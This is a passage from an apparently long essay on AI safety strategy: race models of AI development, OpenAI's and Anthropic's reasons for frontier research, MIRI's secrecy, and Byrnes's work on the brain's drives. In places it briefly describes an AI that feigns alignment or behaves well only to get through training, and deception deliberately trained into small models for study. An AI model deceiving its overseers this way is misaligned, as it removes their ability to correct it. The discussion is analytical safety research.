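- Growth, such as raising money or persuading others to join, because each new person can recruit more. Ord thought that an hour spent on this early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

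He included serial depth as a reason for starting research early, but it was the factor he was least certain about. Some work has to be done in sequence, as when a builder has to finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. In the business examples he knew of, this caused delays of a couple of years at most, and he didn't know whether research on a risk would need decades.

Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, or by 2050 among the most-cited researchers. He thought 25 to 35 years was long enough for growth to be worthwhile. One reader replied that AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and that an early researcher would matter most if AI arrived in ten years, because few others would have started by then.

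Researchers also learn what the problem is by working on it, and interesting results attract people more reliably than plans do. Ord accepted that some early research would be useful for these reasons. The Institute's own work is a good example of the nearsightedness he worried about, since much of it turned out not to fit the neural networks that companies later built. It may not have been a waste, because the people it drew into the field could change direction.

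### A race with nuclear weapons as the precedent

Yudkowsky and Ord treated the builders of AI as setting a deadline, without considering how the builders would respond to one another. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong considered those responses by comparing a race between countries to build AI with the race to build nuclear weapons.

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States had a four-year lead over the Soviet Union and didn't use it to take control of the world. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of months in AI could be worth much more. If AI sped up the invention of everything else, a few months' lead might amount to many generations of technology, and the leader might be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely.

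They also thought that building AI might itself be dangerous. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether testing an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everybody. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis confirmed it after the tests. History therefore offers little evidence of what leaders would have done if the calculations had come out worse. An AI accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one side, so each country would be tempted to take more risk than everyone would choose together.

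Countries also disagree about how large the risk is. Shulman and Armstrong expected those with the most optimistic estimates, or the most careless attitudes, to take the lead. Good evidence about what AI systems would try to do could therefore be useful even if it didn't help anyone invent a safe design, because it could correct the estimate of the most optimistic country, which is the one most likely to cause the disaster.

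They thought a treaty would be more valuable than nuclear arms control and harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for radioactive materials and large equipment, but AI research needed only skilled people and computers. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. (The computers have since become enormous, which makes at least the largest projects easier to find.)

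### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. There are n teams trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

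c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters.

A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

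Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D, which is also its expected utility. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, which gives the second team an expected utility of s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

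s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

which rearranges to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = D/e

or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. As an example, take D = 0.2 and e = 0.5. The leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The second team would get 0.2 by overtaking and 0.2 by staying behind, so it stays behind.

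The formula gives the best case, because lower levels of safety can also be stable. A team that expects to lose anyway is no worse off for being reckless, and if it takes fewer precautions than the formula assumes, the leader must also take fewer to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, and if no team knows even that. The last case sounds odd, but they thought it was close to the truth in 2013. Research groups knew how much money and talent they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

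| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely. If every team's capability is known to all, D shrinks as the field grows, because the second-place team tends to be closer to the leader. If teams don't know even their own capability, each has a smaller chance of winning in a larger field, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. More teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

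Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk unless the risk is already zero. A larger μ also reduces it, because skipping precautions then helps a team less relative to skill. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, merging teams, and steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions gains little.

Surprisingly, the safest case in the table is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two close rivals who know that they are close will cut their precautions to stay ahead of each other. If they didn't know, each would be risking a disaster for an uncertain gain. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the parameters. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know each other's capability and 78% if each knows only its own.

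"Information" here means knowledge of how capable the teams are, so this result is not an argument against the understanding-first strategy. Nobody in the model learns anything about an AI's motivations. The model assumes that the problem of understanding has been solved, since any team can have complete safety if it goes slowly enough, and it shows that a race could end in disaster even then. Each team also chooses only once, so nobody can wait for better knowledge, as people can in some newer models of pacing.

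### If understanding makes safety cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider how safety research would affect their race, but a small extension of their model provides an answer. Everything from here to the experiment below is an addition to their paper and uses invented numbers.

Let understanding change the cost of safety, so that a team's score is c − ks. In the original model k is 1. If k is 0.5, the same precautions slow a team down half as much. To overtake, the second team now has to choose a safety below s − D/k, and the same steps as before give

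s = D/(ke)

up to a maximum of 1. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, cutting k from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If k fell to 0.4, the leader would choose complete safety. Safety doesn't have to be free for everybody to be safe, only cheap enough.

Until safety reaches its maximum, the leader gives up ks = D/e in speed for safety, whatever the value of k. Competition therefore determines how much speed the leader can give up, and the safety gained in return depends on understanding.

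But research can also change the lead. Suppose the work that halves k also helps the second team catch up, so that the lead, D, falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Safety then returns to 0.4 and the chance of disaster to 0.6, the same as before the research. If the work had cut D to 0.05, the chance of disaster would have risen to 0.8.

Spillover therefore works differently here than in the margin, where anything that brings AGI forward does harm. Here, a discovery that makes every team faster by the same amount leaves D unchanged and makes no difference, while one that helps only the teams behind is dangerous. Both effects could matter in practice, because a discovery can shorten the time available for research and also tighten the race.

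It also matters who has the safety knowledge. If only the leader had knowledge that made safety slow it down half as much, the second team would have to take more risk to overtake than winning was worth, so the leader could choose complete safety. If only the second team had it, the leader's safety would fall to about 0.27 and the chance of disaster would rise to about 0.73, because the second team could overtake while being fairly careful. So in the model, it is better to give safety knowledge to everybody than to let it reach only the teams behind. Giving it only to the leader is best, but this assumes that people know who the leader is and that the leader will use it.

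### What people do in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 unit of money each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

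The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. Losing players faced no setback.

The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. The players' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted.

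The rules may explain why a 90% risk didn't frighten people more. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 units each. A player who switches to Unsafe just once wins outright and gets 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, or about 99 on average. A player gains a lot by being *slightly* less safe than the other, as the second team does in *Racing to the Precipice*. If both keep trying to outdo each other until they always choose Unsafe, they tie again, and with a 90% risk each can expect about 7 units.

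Despite the title, the evidence about falling behind is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe also moves players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

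The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. For a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Even this result comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing their predictions fail. In the type of analysis they had planned, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They warn that none of these results shows that one move caused the next.

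The experiment also differs greatly from AI development. The players had only about twenty minutes and a few pounds at stake, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model hurts everybody. Every player had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency and monitoring could make companies less inclined to copy each other's unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. Both can be right if the transparency is about precautions rather than progress, since a company that can see its rival being careful has less reason to fear being undercut. The experiment can't test this, because every player could see both the rival's choices and its position. Hiding only the position from some pairs would be a fairly easy way to do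 so.

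## 2015 to 2023: Building advanced systems in order to understand them

*Racing to the Precipice* assumed that any team could make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, but real developers didn't know how to make an advanced AI safe at any speed. From 2015 onwards, some of the people who worried about this decided to learn how by building advanced systems themselves.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because Musk didn't trust DeepMind. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers who had lost trust in OpenAI founded Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive.

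Safety had already been one motive for building larger models at OpenAI. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and their team then trained GPT-3. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they also wanted AIs that could read and write because experiments about human values would be easier to run on them.

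### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI explained its strategy in a 2018 charter. It would try to build AGI that benefits everyone, but would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It claimed that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities either way, because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough to deal with AGI's effects on society.

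OpenAI also worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

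OpenAI's promise makes sense in the 2013 model, where a leader cuts its precautions because another team is close behind. If the second team drops out, the leader can be more careful. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it would have to decide just when it had the most to lose by giving up. Two companies that each thought the other reckless could both make this promise and never have to keep it.

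OpenAI's current position on the promise is unclear. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five principles for the company and doesn't mention the promise. He does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes any further. That commitment is weaker in one way, since OpenAI could collaborate for a while and then resume the race, but it doesn't depend on a rival being close to building AGI. That June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the same five principles guide its work, but the old charter, including the promise, was still on its website that month. Altman also said the company would be open about when and why its principles change, but *Our principles* doesn't explain what happened to the promise.

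Journalists have noticed a wider shift at OpenAI. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* finds that the company emphasizes economic benefits more than it did in 2018. Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reports that it dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business. However, the wording of a mission statement is fairly weak evidence of what a company does.

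### Why Anthropic wanted frontier models

Anthropic made the research case in more detail. It thinks science goes slowly without close contact with the thing being studied, and that nobody can work out from an armchair which safety problems will arise. That alone would only justify experiments on *some* AI. Anthropic gives four reasons why the experiments need frontier models, the most capable in existence:

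- The most serious problems may only arise in systems close to human level. A model that doesn't know it is in training, for example, can't behave well just to get through training.
- Some safety methods only work on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, which is no use if its criticisms make no sense.
- Researchers need to know how problems and methods change as models grow, since the models they are worried about don't exist yet.
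- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will want compelling evidence, and Anthropic expects that only large models can provide it.

Anthropic also argued that it had to develop its own model rather than pay to use another company's. Researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need more access than an ordinary customer gets.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made a similar claim, that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that safety progress needs to increase relative to capability progress. The first claim could be true without this happening, because a company can do its best safety work in the same year that its capabilities grow even faster.

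The other part of Anthropic's case is that a company that trains and sells leading models can show that precautions are affordable, and its rivals may copy them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains one way it works. When somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

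### Working at the front and winning

The research argument doesn't require a careful company to build AGI first, so someone could accept it and still reject the safety argument for racing, which is that careful companies should get to AGI before careless ones. A company that only wants to study frontier models can be happy in second place, share its safety findings with the leader and welcome anything that slows everybody down, all of which are much harder for a company that thinks it has to win.

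The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same distinction about influence in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A race to the top means setting an example that others feel pressure to follow, which a company can do from second place. But Amodei also uses a version of the other argument. He wrote in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

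A company may have to do much the same things to stay at the front as to win. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic's safety work will involve, warns that this work could suffer if the company can't find enough computing power, botches a major training run or misses a big change in how people build AI, all of which would also worry a company that only wanted to win.

Some invented numbers show how much a place at the front could be worth. Suppose a dangerous tendency first appears in frontier models W months before AGI. A safety team at the front can study it for W months, and a team L months behind the front can study it for W − L. But if the first team's company also brings AGI forward by b months, the team only has W − b. Being at the front therefore gives more time only if

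b < L

With W = 18 and L = 12, the team behind gets six months. The team at the front gets 14 months if b is 4, but only three if b is 15. If L were larger than W, the team behind would not see the problem before AGI arrived, the situation that most worries Anthropic. The calculation assumes that nobody already at the front would do the research, but OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams when Anthropic started.

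### MIRI chooses theory and secrecy

By contrast, MIRI's researchers were trying to become less confused about alignment. Soares called this work "deconfusion" in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) and compared it to the history of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a great deal by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later reduced his findings to a few equations that anybody could learn. Soares thought that nobody had yet done for alignment what Maxwell did for electromagnetism, and that even words such as "optimization" were too vague to build on.

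Soares also thought that people could build AGI without clearing up this confusion. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, selecting for people who had more children, but people ended up with goals of their own and invented birth control. He feared that developers would get a similar result by training a system until it was extremely capable. An experimenter who was still confused might not know what to look for in such a system.

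At the same time, MIRI decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It was the first prominent AI research group to stop publishing all its findings openly, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger of publishing. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for each result to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if a theory of alignment were like that, MIRI should share it with everyone. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A theory of alignment might be more like probability theory, and nobody could tell in advance.

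Anthropic later mostly kept its capability research private and published its safety research. This policy only works if people can tell the two apart, which Soares didn't think anybody could do reliably.

Soares had other reasons for secrecy. Researchers avoided whole areas of thought because they hadn't checked whether an idea there might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-finished ideas took time, and hardly anyone outside MIRI was using its results. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

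People outside MIRI had mixed reactions. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to try this, if only to see what happened. On LessWrong, where Bensinger (2018) posted the announcement in *On MIRI's new research directions*, one student worried about spending a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another commenter pointed out that future researchers learn the subject by reading published work, and a third argued that several independent teams were less likely to miss the same fatal flaw. Someone who knew about biosecurity was more sympathetic, because people in that field also avoid discussing some defences in public in case they give attackers ideas.

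The complaint that MIRI was uncooperative is partly about who had access to its research. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says a secretive central organisation could be useful if the best researchers shared everything inside it and nothing outside, but that MIRI didn't achieve this. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* asks whether independent researchers can still do useful work when both MIRI and OpenAI keep so much of their research private, and suggests that a safety organisation could give outsiders access under confidentiality agreements. Soares had allowed for sharing findings with selected groups, but outsiders could not know what they were missing.

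A commenter on *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* estimates that the confidential period lasted four or five years. He thinks MIRI may have been trying to build an aligned AI itself, and that it changed direction when it saw that this wouldn't work. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy did any good, because the benefit would be a discovery that capability researchers never made. Soares expected secrecy to matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI, since MIRI's ideas wouldn't have time to influence it. Companies have since made enormous progress with deep learning without access to MIRI's private work, so the secrets may not have been much use to them.

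### What actually needed a frontier model

Anthropic's own record in 2023 only partly supports its argument, because several of the discoveries it names came from models far smaller than the largest. Before the company existed, some of its researchers had found understandable circuits inside models that process images. They then had success with small language models, and found a mechanism that seems to explain much of how such a model learns from examples in its prompt. Anthropic said this kind of research, called interpretability, might one day reveal whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

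Anthropic even preferred small models for some of its most worrying experiments. It planned to train deception and similar traits into them deliberately, and said it wouldn't do this with models capable of serious harm. Researchers can use such experiments to learn how to detect deception, or whether further training removes it. But they have to study a much larger model itself to learn whether *ordinary* training would make it deceptive.

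The case for large models is stronger for methods such as Constitutional AI and for studies of how behaviour changes with size. But even if a method needs a certain level of ability, researchers who are two years behind can try it two years later. Whether that is too late depends on how close AGI is. A fairer test would repeat the same experiment on models of many sizes, record where each result first appears, and measure how long it took before researchers outside the leading companies had a model that good. Without such a test, it is easy to conclude that a study needed a frontier model when the researchers just happened to have one.

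The claim that Anthropic had to build its own models also looks weaker now. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can look inside the model and retrain it, though the best models usually aren't released this way. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. According to the news site Infobae in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. If this works, safety researchers can study frontier models without founding another company to build them. They would still need the developer's permission, which a critic of OpenAI couldn't have counted on in 2021.

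According to Infobae, Amodei also wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside these models. More than three years earlier, his company had called frontier research necessary for safety. His admission means that building the models has so far gone faster than understanding them, though it doesn't show that the research failed, since the models changed enormously in that time.

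### Whether the new companies made the race worse

Anthropic saw from the start that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this. It once held back a product, the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began to deploy Claude by March 2023, when other companies' public models had narrowed the gap. The delay showed real restraint and had some commercial cost, but a rule of waiting for others to catch up only works for a company that another is about to overtake.

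By September 2026, Anthropic was leading the commercial AI race. Alberto Romero wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that he thought others would struggle to catch them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public.

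The two leading companies were both new competitors whose founders had wanted to make AI safer. In most cases in the 2013 model, extra teams make disaster more likely. It is harder to say what would have happened without these two companies. The same people might have built similar models at Google, perhaps more slowly, or Google might have faced so little competition that it released much less. Either way, two well-funded companies at the front probably affected the speed of the others.

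Against this, Anthropic can point to rivals that have copied it. Soon after Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This is how the race to the top is meant to work. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists, but objects that Anthropic runs two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and draws other companies into both. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate.

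### Whether it matters who is in the lead

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of putting careful people in the lead. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". They compare AI developers with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who neglected the safety manual for a machine that scientists understood well. AI developers have no such manual, so even those with good intentions wouldn't know what to do.

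Yudkowsky didn't think the careful companies were very careful either. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he complained that "there is no good guy group in AGI" and described what such a group would need, including trustworthy leaders and the ability to keep its research from leaking. MIRI later publicly asked Anthropic and DeepMind for their alignment plans in *A challenge for AGI organizations*, which reports Yudkowsky's impression that neither had one. MIRI gave OpenAI credit for at least publishing a plan, though Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it. When Anthropic published its views a few months later, it described its plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more, which is a normal way to do research but not what MIRI had asked for.

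In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says the odds of losing control of AI depend largely on developers' choices and are not fixed. He thinks it matters how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a careless company's AGI would cause a disaster 70% of the time and a careful company's 60%, and the careful company has a 30% chance of getting there first. Its joining the race then lowers the overall risk from 70% to 67%. If the extra competition also raises both companies' risk by four percentage points, the total is 71%, and the careful company should have stayed out. But if care could bring its own risk down to 20% before the effect of competition, the total would be 59%, and joining would be clearly worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares think both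 companies' risks are close to 100%, so it makes no difference who wins.

How little anyone understands these models strengthens the argument that disaster is nearly certain, but doesn't prove it. A developer can notice that something looks wrong and stop without knowing the cause, though this only helps if the problem appears in time and the developer does stop. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist. It said that its job in the worst case would be to warn the world so that it could prevent such systems from being developed. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, but Infobae notes that he hasn't committed Anthropic to slowing down alone.

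## 2021 to 2026: Understanding the brain's drives before its learning is copied

Anthropic and OpenAI build models and then try to find out what motivates them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, would rather learn from a system that already exists, the human brain. According to *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he has studied the problem since 2019, first in his free time and now at the nonprofit Astera Institute.

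Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex. Nobody knows how it works yet, but he expects somebody to copy or reinvent it eventually. He hopes that by then people will understand a different part of the brain, which determines which goals the algorithm learns.

### The learner and what steers it

In *Two subsystems*, from a series of posts first published in 2022, Byrnes divides the brain by which parts "learn from scratch". These parts produce useless signals at first, like a neural network with random weights, and become useful only by learning during the animal's life. He calls them the Learning Subsystem and says they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, and genes specify what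 its circuits do.

Some of these circuits act alone, such as those that control vomiting or give a cold person goosebumps. Others send rewards to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel and a person have fairly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while the person's rewards high social status. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can become very good at either chess or Go, depending on what its programmers reward.

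The Steering Subsystem also has its own senses. A mouse runs away when a dark shape grows larger overhead, because the shape might be a bird. Genes can't connect this reaction to particular neurons in the visual cortex, because what those neurons represent depends on what the mouse has seen. The brainstem has a simpler visual system, in which genes can wire a bird detector directly to the circuit that makes the mouse run.

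Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. His account therefore differs from the discredited theory it resembles, in which a newer, cleverer brain sits on top of a "lizard brain".

The scientist Adam Marblestone gives a sympathetic account of the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put many specific instructions there and a more general learning machine in the cortex. Marblestone still calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and he isn't entirely independent, since he comments on Byrnes's drafts.

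Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists would reject learning from scratch, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex itself. If they are right, the part of the brain that learns is much less separate from the part that supplies the drives than his strategy requires.

### What happens if somebody copies only the learner

Anyone who copied the Learning Subsystem would still have to give it rewards. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes imagines developers who have a slot in their code labelled "reward function" but don't know what to put in it.

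The AI would need a few built-in drives to become intelligent. Byrnes thinks it would need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people and language. Otherwise it might study the shapes of clouds indefinitely. But it wouldn't need compassion or guilt, since high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and can still understand the world well.

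So developers could build a very capable AI with no concern for anybody, and Byrnes expects them to do so by default because nobody knows how to program that concern. They might instead reward something no animal has ever had a drive for, such as increasing a company's bank balance. They might prefer to give the AI a drive to do whatever its supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to program that either.

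Even a sensible reward wouldn't directly determine the AI's goals. People come to want to get out of debt, for example, through a complicated interaction between their innate drives and what they learn about the world. An AI that copied the brain's learning would also develop goals that its programmers never wrote down.

At first, developers could deal with bad behaviour by turning the AI off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work and be profitable as long as the AI is weak enough to control. After that it would fail catastrophically because, as Carlsmith argued, some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them. Developers who noticed the problem in time might search the published literature for a better reward function, and Byrnes wants them to find one.

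### How an instinct can respond to an idea

Human social instincts are an obvious place to look, since they sometimes make people care about each other. They are difficult to explain because of what Byrnes calls the "symbol grounding problem". In his review of 2024, also called *My AGI safety research*, he points out that hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute feels very different from hearing that Fang does. The hypothalamus has no concept of these people. The cortex stores knowledge about them in patterns that no gene could have labelled in advance, yet the right pattern somehow triggers the right feeling.

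Byrnes's answer begins with circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explains that each one learns to predict one particular thing the Steering Subsystem is about to do. At first, many neurons in the Learning Subsystem feed into it. Connections that help it predict survive, and the others weaken. For example, babies laugh when they sense a little danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter could gradually come to recognise more abstract mixtures of danger and safety, until the grown child laughs at a joke.

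Goslings may be a simpler example, which Byrnes works through in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to an object it sees and follows it around. He suggests that a crude innate detector picks out anything roughly like a mother, which can include boots and boxes. The detector then trains a Thought Assessor to recognise that particular object, and the training stops when the period ends. Evolution only has to supply a rough rule for finding the mother, not a description of what she looks like.

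The instincts that matter most for AI safety have to respond to other people's feelings. When you see a man get punched in the stomach, the thought of him being punched overlaps with the thought of *you* being punched, so the Thought Assessor that predicts cringing sends a weak signal. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It gives the Steering Subsystem a sign of what the other person feels, and an innate circuit can react to that sign.

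The reaction can also be unkind, as in a circuit that produces a negative reward whenever somebody else is happy and you aren't, which would be a crude form of envy. Byrnes admits he reached this idea partly by elimination, since he couldn't think of another way to build most social instincts.

For years Byrnes had no worked example. By the end of 2024 he had an account that covered compassion, spite and the drive to feel liked or admired. He turned it into a 26-page preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), whose third version came out in May 2026. The account combines simple visual detectors in the brainstem, supervised learning in the amygdala, involuntary attention and changes in how fast parts of the brain learn. Byrnes calls it a sketch of an answer, which seems fair. Existing neuroscience supports the pieces, but that doesn't establish that the brain combines them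 this way.

Testing it would require much better data. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, each with its own job, and Byrnes says nobody has measured most of them. Marblestone thinks the work would need very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years.

### Which part of the brain to study first

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes explicitly describes a race between two kinds of neuroscience. He wants a form of differential progress in which researchers work out the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, "ideally with a very long gap between them". If they worked out the cortex first, people would have algorithms capable of AGI and might want to make them compassionate, but wouldn't know how.

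He thinks research on how the brain learns is ahead of research on its drives, and that the order should be reversed. Nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the parts that learn, such as the cortex, which he believes is also easier to understand because it is much more uniform. He would like work on the cortex to go more slowly anyway, to leave more time for alignment research.

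Byrnes proposes changing what people study. His post doesn't ask neuroscientists to withhold what they discover about the cortex, and unlike MIRI after 2018, he publishes long accounts of how he thinks both subsystems work.

He particularly wants progress in connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to each other. One objection is that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex. Byrnes replies that the cortex's wiring mostly records what an animal has learned, like the weights of a trained network, and gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm that produced it. The wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem is much closer to the program itself. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, add that the detailed maps so far are cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex, which leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and sociality. Even *A case that whole brain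 emulation research is net harmful* allows that connectomics could be an exception, as long as it doesn't reveal the learning algorithm.

Byrnes's reply seems good but leaves out another way for capability to benefit. The Steering Subsystem also contains the drives that an AI would need to become intelligent, so researchers looking for compassion might find a better form of curiosity. Marblestone gives capability researchers a reason to look, since he argues in his essay that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored what signals to train on. The benefit to capability probably isn't zero, but it would be small if developers could find these drives by trial and error, as they did when they used curiosity to train AIs on difficult video games.

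The maps may also come too late to affect either side. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton lab that led the mapping of an adult fruit fly's brain replied that even mapping a mouse brain within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. Existing imaging methods don't scale well, and people still have to proofread the results. The engineer thought whole primate brains would take a few decades, even on an optimistic view. Byrnes answered that he had only called the dates possible, and that labelling each neuron with its own barcode might make tracing far easier.

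A map of the human brain might also help with whole brain emulation, running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. Byrnes would like emulation to come before other kinds of AGI, because people would have a better idea of what they were getting. But he thinks that anybody who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build an AI that works like a brain, and that somebody probably would. The Princeton engineer also expected other kinds of AGI to arrive well before emulation.

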